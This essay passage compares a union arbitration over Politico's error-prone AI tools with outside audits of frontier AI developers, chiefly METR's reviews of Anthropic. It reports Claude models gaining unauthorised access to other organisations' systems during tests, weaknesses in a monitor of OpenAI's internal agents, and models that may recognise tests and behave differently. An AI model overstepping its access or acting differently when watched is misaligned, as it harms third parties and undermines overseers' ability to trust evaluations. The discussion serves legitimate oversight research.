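It is also unclear how much supervision the tool had. The union reports that the arbitrator found no human editing. MediaPost's *AI Fail*, a commentary based on Nieman Lab's reporting of the hearing transcript, says the tool was under editorial control but worked so fast that editors could barely keep up. If so, the editors could do little more than watch, which falls short of oversight.

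The second tool, the Capitol AI Report-Builder, launched in March 2025 for subscribers to Politico Pro, an expensive service for policy professionals. A subscriber entered a topic and received an AI-written report of about 500 words that no editor had read, with a headline and citations to articles by Politico's journalists.

Staff tested the tool by asking about lobby groups they had made up. Tani (2025), in *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*, reports that the tool described a "Basket Weavers Guild" as lobbying Congress on data privacy and a "League of Left-Handed Plumbers" as supporting a tax break for tips. Both issues are the kind of policy debate Politico covers. In another report, the tool wrote about the "potential overturning" of Roe v. Wade, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court had overturned in 2022. Politico itself had revealed that the court was about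 to overturn it.

Few subscribers would ask a trick question like the one about basket weavers, but they pay Politico partly to learn who is lobbying for what. A tool that gives confident answers about groups missing from the archive could mislead them about this.

### The company's defence

Politico told Tani that a customisable summary of its content was its subscribers' most requested feature, and that they were "thrilled" with the early results. It described the tool as a beta test and a work in progress. Management had compared it to a search engine for Politico's existing journalism. The product team had corrected some of the errors staff reported, including the one about Roe v. Wade.

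These are reasonable points, although the comparison with a search engine is weak. A search engine may return irrelevant articles, but it would not normally write a new paragraph about the plumbers' views on tax.

Workers told Reiber (2025), in *AI in Court*, that Politico at first called its Live Summaries "just transcripts" and argued that the tool did not affect reporters' jobs because reporters do not transcribe events. Reiber is a union member writing for a socialist organisation, and this is the workers' version of what management said. If their account is accurate, the argument was poor, because summarising a debate means choosing what matters and putting it in new words, which is a large part of a political reporter's work on debate night.

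Joe Schatz, Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, testified for management at the hearing on 11 July 2025. Asked if he would publish some of Report-Builder's faulty output as articles, he replied that it "does not reflect reality, so in that sense, no". He then argued that the tool was "outside the newsroom", and so not subject to its standards, because product and engineering staff had built it and no editorial worker reviewed what it wrote. Andrew Deck of Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, obtained the transcript, and *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025) quotes his report.

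This was management's most important argument, and it was circular. The union complained that nobody in the newsroom had checked the reports, and Schatz cited that same fact as the reason nobody had to check them.

The contract's wording also weakened this argument. It covered AI used by "Politico or its employees", which on an ordinary reading includes the engineers. It also counted organising information as newsgathering, and Report-Builder organised information that Politico's reporters had collected. The union's summary of the award does not explain how the arbitrator dealt with the argument, but he cannot have accepted it, because he found that the contract required human oversight of both tools.

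Schatz conceded that Politico's product "does not reflect reality" because he had to answer a direct question at the hearing. A publisher answering a press council by letter would be unlikely to volunteer this.

### The award and the shutdown

On 26 November 2025, the arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken its union contract with its use of both tools, by giving the union no notice or chance to bargain and by publishing without human oversight. He called some of Report-Builder's output "erroneous and even absurd", according to Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*. Wang (2025), a Harvard law student writing on a labour law blog, called the ruling one of the first on whether such AI protections in journalism are enforceable.

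In a message to staff, Politico's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and its global editor-in-chief, John Harris, promised to respect the decision and keep to the contract. Most of the message was about competition from technology companies and the need to adapt quickly, and it did not discuss the errors. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) reproduces the message in full.

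After the award, the two sides spent months negotiating a remedy. In May 2026 the union announced in NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* that Politico would close Report-Builder and would not revive Live Summaries.

| Date | Event | Months since the first grievance |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Live Summaries at the convention; first grievance | 0 |
| October 2024 | Live Summaries at the vice-presidential debate | 2 |
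| March 2025 | Report-Builder goes live | 7 |
| July 2025 | Hearing | 11 |
| November 2025 | Award | 15 |
| May 2026 | Agreement to end both tools | 21 |

The union's announcement dates the first grievances over the two products to August 2024, but Report-Builder did not go live until March 2025, so the first grievance must have been about the convention. Tani reports that the union filed a complaint in 2025. For Report-Builder, the process took about 14 months from launch to agreement.

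The dates also suggest that a pending grievance did little to restrain Politico. It used Live Summaries again at the debate, then launched a second AI tool without giving the notice the union was already demanding for the first. Report-Builder seems to have stayed available after the award, since according to the May announcement Politico "will" shut it down.

Politico is still pursuing AI. Tobitt (September 2026) reported in *How Politico has boosted AI innovation by moving to one headless CMS* that it was changing its publishing software, partly to become more innovative. It is also testing a connection that lets some energy subscribers use its reporting inside Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, according to Editor and Publisher's *POLITICO begins testing MCP linking its energy journalism to AI tools*. A subscriber could presumably ask one of these chatbots for a report much like Report-Builder's.

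A Politico editor probably could not check such a report, because another company's model would write it in a private conversation. Politico could also argue, with more justification than Schatz had, that the subscriber is the one using AI. The contract's human oversight clause may therefore offer little protection against similar errors in the new product.

### The arbitrator as an auditor

The arbitrator was more independent of Politico than most hired auditors are of their clients. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, chose Algorithm Audit as its auditor and kept several awkward questions out of the assignment. Politico could not choose the arbitrator or limit the questions on its own, because the union helped choose the arbitrator and had brought the complaint. Arbitrators depend on both unions and employers for future work, which may tempt some of them to give each side part of what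 it wants. But according to the union, the Politico award went against the company on every main point.

Arbitration is weaker on publication, because awards stay private unless someone releases them. The website Just Security has posted all 39 pages of the Attiah award, but the public knows the Politico award mainly through passages that the union and sympathetic writers chose to quote. The NewsGuild announced the ruling in the same week that it launched a national campaign called "News Not Slop", so it had a strong reason to pick the most damaging lines. Independent reporting on the transcript supports the union's account of the errors, and Politico's leaders did not dispute the findings in their message to staff. But any passages in which the arbitrator sided with management are much less likely to have reached the public.

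The arbitrator had documents, testimony and examples of what the tools had written. Nothing suggests that he examined their code, although the Dutch justice inspectors did examine the code of OxRec, the probation algorithm. He did not need to, because the dispute was about what the tools had published and whether anyone had checked it. Politico's staff could use Report-Builder themselves, and they tested it with invented lobby groups. This was a simple form of the highest level of access, which is running the system.

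Unions also have a legal right to information they need to handle a grievance. If an employer withholds it, they can file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces labour law. On 4 August 2025, about three weeks after the hearing, the union accused Politico of refusing to provide information, according to the docket in NLRB's *POLITICO LLC* (2025). The board approved the charge's withdrawal the next day. The docket does not specify what information the union wanted, which may have had nothing to do with AI.

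The case is weak evidence of how accurate the tools were. The union naturally presented the worst examples, and neither side appears to have offered an error rate. The Washington Post's testers used a flawed method, but they at least counted how many podcast scripts failed. The arbitrator, however, could decide the case without a count. Even if a tool made a serious mistake in only one report out of a thousand, Politico would still have broken a promise of human oversight if no human was overseeing it.

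The arbitrator went beyond this evidence when he compared AI with people. He wrote that if accuracy and accountability are the baseline, then AI "as used in these instances" cannot yet rival human output. This was probably true of unedited summaries on a homepage. But nobody seems to have measured how many mistakes Politico's reporters make when they cover a debate live, so the award is not good evidence about AI in journalism generally. The phrase "as used in these instances" also makes his claim narrower than the union's publicity suggests.

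The arbitration's effect is easier to establish than the effect of most audits. Politico ended both products after a ruling against them and negotiations about that ruling. The company may also have had commercial reasons to drop Report-Builder, but it defended the tool at the 2025 hearing and had told Tani that subscribers liked it.

Neither those subscribers nor the readers of the live summaries had any part in the case. A union represents its members and decides which grievances to pursue and what to accept in a settlement. At Politico, the journalists' interest in their reputations coincided with the readers' interest in accurate news. In another dispute, a union might let management keep using a faulty tool in return for higher pay or a promise of no layoffs, and readers could not appeal.

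### Other contracts

An award does not bind arbitrators elsewhere, although they may find it persuasive. Outcomes depend heavily on how each contract describes the employer's duty. Shortly after the Politico award, another arbitrator rejected a union's complaint that the transport company Transdev had created a supervisor's job without telling it first. According to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Arbitration/Job Posting (Arb.)* (2025), the contract required ten days' notice of documents about new policies or procedures, and the arbitrator decided that a new job was neither. An employer could similarly introduce an AI tool without notice if the contract required notice only for tools that affect job duties and management persuaded the arbitrator that this one did not.

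Several other news organisations have agreed to AI clauses. CJR reports that the contract ABC News staff ratified in early 2025 bars layoffs of current employees because of generative AI. Management must also give notice before introducing AI systems into newsroom work, negotiate over their effects and meet the union twice a year to discuss them. These terms protect jobs well, but CJR's description of them does not include a promise like Politico's to apply journalistic standards, so an ABC journalist might find it harder to bring a case about errors alone. In October 2026, staff at The Philadelphia Inquirer approved a three-year contract with new limits on AI, according to Editor and Publisher's *Philadelphia Inquirer employees approve new contract with AI guardrails*.

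Some employers resist such clauses even when they accept the principle. The New York Times already prohibits generative AI in its newsroom without human guidance and review. But according to a union negotiator interviewed for CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026), its managers struck out or changed most of the union's AI proposals in April 2026, including one for human oversight of any use of AI. The company wants to stay flexible as the technology changes. Tyson Evans, a senior executive at ProPublica, gave a similar reason for not making explicit guarantees in a multiyear contract.

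A clause written for today's chatbots may fit badly in three years, so this concern is fair. But it is a weaker argument against requiring human oversight, which Politico's contract did without naming any particular technology. If a company keeps the rule in its own policy rather than in a contract, it can change the rule whenever it likes, and no arbitrator can hold the company to it.

Most American journalists have no such contract. A 2022 Pew Research Center survey found that about one in six belonged to a union. Those who do may still have to wait a long time for a ruling, and newsrooms owned by the same company can have different protections.

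The newspaper chain McClatchy uses an AI tool built on Anthropic's Claude to rewrite reporters' stories for particular audiences. Unions at papers including the Miami Herald and The Kansas City Star have filed grievances, arguing that their contracts required notice of major technological changes. No arbitration decision in these cases appears to be public. At the Sacramento Bee, whose union contract has AI provisions, reporters withhold their bylines from the rewritten stories. At the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which has no union, the stories carry the reporter's name and a note that AI helped produce them. According to CJR, a McClatchy executive said the company would put reporters' bylines on AI-generated content wherever a union contract did not forbid it.

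## Outside audits of frontier AI models

The tool that rewrites reporters' stories for McClatchy's newspapers runs on Claude, a frontier model from the American company Anthropic. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Journalists can check what the tool writes, but neither they nor their unions can examine the model itself. A few outside bodies, including the American non-profit METR, are able to examine frontier models and the companies that make them. In 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about the dangers of its models, then spent eleven weeks studying how fast the company was improving them.

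### Government testers and invited evaluators

Some governments test models themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) mentions that the UK AI Security Institute tested the company's Claude Mythos 5 and reported an incident that happened during the tests.

Developers also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and reports early talks with others, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic wants evaluators who know how tests of frontier models can go wrong and who hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

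Under the unusual arrangement announced on 15 October, six METR staff received company equipment, office space and access to internal tools close to that of Anthropic's own risk team, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. According to its headline, Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. The company can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

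### The October review of misalignment risk

In its August risk report, Anthropic claimed that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. On 20 October, METR published a review of this claim, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They had started before the new arrangement and did not have the access it offered.

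Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it altogether, but it did neither. The reviewers made minor changes in response to its comments and kept all their conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That is limited reassurance, since Anthropic is working to make its models more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

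A reader of the public report could not have reached that last conclusion, so access to even one unredacted document was useful. The reviewers still had to rely on Anthropic's account of its own tests.

### The November assessment of faster research

METR had much better access for its next study, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If Anthropic's current models help develop their successors, the company might build dangerous models before it has adequate safeguards.

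According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

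The central measure was a ratio:

speed-up = rate of improvement since October 2025 ÷ rate from March 2024 to October 2025

METR measured improvement mainly with AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. A speed-up of 2 means the company now makes as much progress in a year as it used to in two.

| Method | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
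| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The 1.4 figure is hard to reconcile with the headline. METR offered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Benchmarks also cover only well-specified tasks, and as Anthropic's models get closer to full marks on them, further progress becomes harder to measure.

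METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If the company's rate of progress has doubled, this means it would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. It was confident only that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information and, according to the assessment, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future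 models.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and to say whether its findings depended on that evidence. It published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. Australia's Ombudsman knew less than that when officials first withheld legal advice about Robodebt.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, because an accurate description of a better training method would help its competitors. But the redactions also protect its commercial lead, and an outsider cannot tell how much text it removed for each purpose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the study at all. He also endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena could give lawmakers the evidence without giving it to competitors, if the lawmakers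 kept it confidential.

### What METR found in the private report

METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In August, the company publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

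The public statement was not false. It did leave readers more confident than Anthropic was that the speed-up was below 2.

The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the larger study, found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold. METR still agreed that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

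Its reviews have followed this pattern since at least May, when METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

| Claim by Anthropic | METR on the conclusion | METR on the supporting case |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February 2026 | Agreed that the risk was very low | Inadequate |
| Misalignment, August 2026 | Best guess that the risk was low | Far from adequate to rule out misalignment |
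| Automated research, August 2026 | Agreed that the risk was low | The company may already have crossed its own threshold |

In the February case, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, such as its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

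A sceptic might see three polite agreements with a client. But METR gave its reasons each time, and they were often unflattering to Anthropic.

### Whether Anthropic changed anything

METR's reviews have changed what Anthropic publishes. METR published two versions of its May review. One covered the February report as METR had received it, and the other anticipated Anthropic's changes to the public text. In March, METR (2026) had done much the same when reviewing a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, after Anthropic sent it a new version of that report.

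Preparing for METR led Anthropic to a more important discovery. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but it might not have looked again if it had not been preparing to share transcripts with an outsider.

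There is no public evidence that a METR review has led Anthropic to delay, restrict or retrain a model. The company reported in September that it had slowed some training to improve safety, but the slowdown followed a series of incidents and came before METR's autumn reviews.

The effects of METR's work at other companies are similarly uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

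### How independent METR is

Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague with no such conflict to review that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR says some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and its offices are in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR as an organisation would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, who generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

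The last objection is the most serious. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor. The staffing argument also has some force, because the November study took only about half a year of one person's work, even though it was long for such a review.

The social ties are harder to judge. They could make METR's staff more lenient, but the published reviews contain criticisms that a captured evaluator would probably have left out. Still, the public can't see what METR chose not to investigate. Midway through the November study, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The decision resembles DUO's choice to keep awkward legal questions out of Algorithm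 Audit's assignment, except that METR's readers were told about the cancellation.

### Proposals for better audits

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 paper led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, defines four AI Assurance Levels to make it easier to compare how much confidence different audits justify. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. The upper levels require techniques that do not yet exist.

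On this scale, METR's October review looks like a fairly basic audit. The November study was deeper because METR could question staff and analyse internal data, but it ended after eleven weeks and could not have ruled out deliberate deception. Assurance levels would help readers tell the two apart, since both might otherwise be seen simply as "independent reviews".

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors learn too little if they can only send a model questions and read its answers. With "white-box" access, auditors can also study the model's internal calculations and retrain it to see what it can do. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors also need "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, documentation and the results of the company's own tests.

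In the experiments by Goyal, Cen and Ho, extra queries often helped small artificial auditors more than access to a model's internals did, but that access was decisive when a developer cheated. METR's November study relied mostly on information from outside the model. Mowshowitz points out that public models alone could suggest that progress jumped once and then continued at its old pace. Scores for unreleased models made that explanation much less plausible. An auditor with complete access to every released model, but not to those scores, might have reached the wrong conclusion.

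In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, questions whether "audit" is the right idea. She argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way of measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Evaluators of frontier models often have neither the precise figures nor the agreed rules that accountants rely on. She therefore wants outsiders to investigate open questions as scientists do, and to publish as much of their evidence as possible.

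Publication would let other scientists form their own views and show which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. Cotra judges a study by whether a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as the investigator can. In her opinion, METR's study of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face came fairly close to that standard. The November study did badly on the same test, more because of Anthropic's choice than METR's.

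The two proposals are more compatible than they first appear. An auditor can verify whether a company followed its stated security procedures even though nobody knows how to measure misalignment. *Frontier AI Auditing* also accepts that some details must stay confidential, so it relies on trusted auditors with deep access. The remaining disagreement is about how much the public should have to trust those auditors. METR conceded in November that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

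The timing of an audit also matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally during a single month. In a June progress report, METR (2026) argued that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising than reviewing a single model at release. A company may use a model internally long before selling it, so a review at release can come too late.

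### What the law requires

The EU comes closest to requiring outside assessment. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to their own tests. They can skip the independent tests if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early enough and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could become important because few organisations have the necessary expertise.

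California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, mainly requires disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, so a developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments agreed when the governor signed it in December 2025 brought it close to the Californian law, and like that law, it does not require developers to hire an auditor. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an outside check on software that ranks job applicants, but the state will not require one for a frontier model that such software might use.

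Developers have promised more than American law requires. Anthropic says it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Each company still decides whom to invite under such a pledge, and on what terms.

### The comparison with newsrooms and public agencies

Writers on frontier audits usually compare them with audits in other industries. Amodei uses banking, Gyges uses accountancy, and *Frontier AI Auditing* discusses company accounts, consumer products and food. Birhane and colleagues surveyed audits of government algorithms and commercial AI, but the academic studies they covered stop in 2022. Nobody appears to have compared frontier developers with newsrooms and welfare agencies, so the parallels and differences below are inferred from the separate cases.

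Payment is a smaller problem for METR than it was for the auditors that DUO and its ministry hired. But METR depends on Anthropic for access that it can't get elsewhere. Payment from a common pool, as in the trial with environmental auditors, might help consultancies that work for AI developers, but it would not protect an evaluator whose client can revoke its access.

Anthropic has a better case for secrecy than the Telegraph, which refused to tell its regulator, IPSO, how a fake story had got into the paper. The Telegraph's answer would not have helped a competitor. IPSO responded to the missing evidence by ruling against the paper. METR can't easily do the same, because it usually sees the evidence that is withheld from its readers. Readers could still apply IPSO's rule by giving Anthropic no credit for any reassuring claim that rests on redacted material.

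METR's findings are also not binding. The Dutch justice inspectors could not order the probation service to stop using OxRec either, but the service answers to a ministry and the ministry answers to parliament. Politico had to accept an arbitrator's ruling because it had signed a contract with its journalists. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote its own safety policy and can amend it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for automated research among the policy changes, so the company had recently revised the criterion METR was using to judge it.

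The technical differences are larger. The Dutch inspectors could compare OxRec's code with a published formula and try all 2.9 million combinations of answers. Nobody can write down the right answer to everything a frontier model might be asked. A 20-word question drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible forms. Most are nonsense, but an auditor could test only a tiny sample of the rest. Full access to the code would not solve this, because a model's behaviour depends mainly on billions of numbers learned in training, and there is no published formula to check those numbers against.

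Frontier models also change much faster than OxRec's software. The faults in that software dated from 2018, so the inspectors' findings still applied when they reported in 2025. METR published its view of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, 16 weeks later. If the company was improving its models at twice the old rate, they advanced as much in those 16 weeks as they once did in more than seven months. METR's agreement that the July models posed little risk is therefore weaker evidence about the models the company was using by November.

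A frontier model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas a formula for predicting reoffending gives an inspector the same result as a probation worker who enters the same answers. In its August report, Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its own assessment and notes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. An OpenAI researcher goes much further in *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, arguing that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how models would act without human control, and that models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not.

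That may be too pessimistic, because auditors can go beyond staged tests and read records of what models did in ordinary work and how the company trained them. Anthropic found its fourth incident in old transcripts. The company had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to real systems. However, an auditor can read such records only if the company has kept them and hands them over, and even Anthropic's own first search missed the relevant ones.
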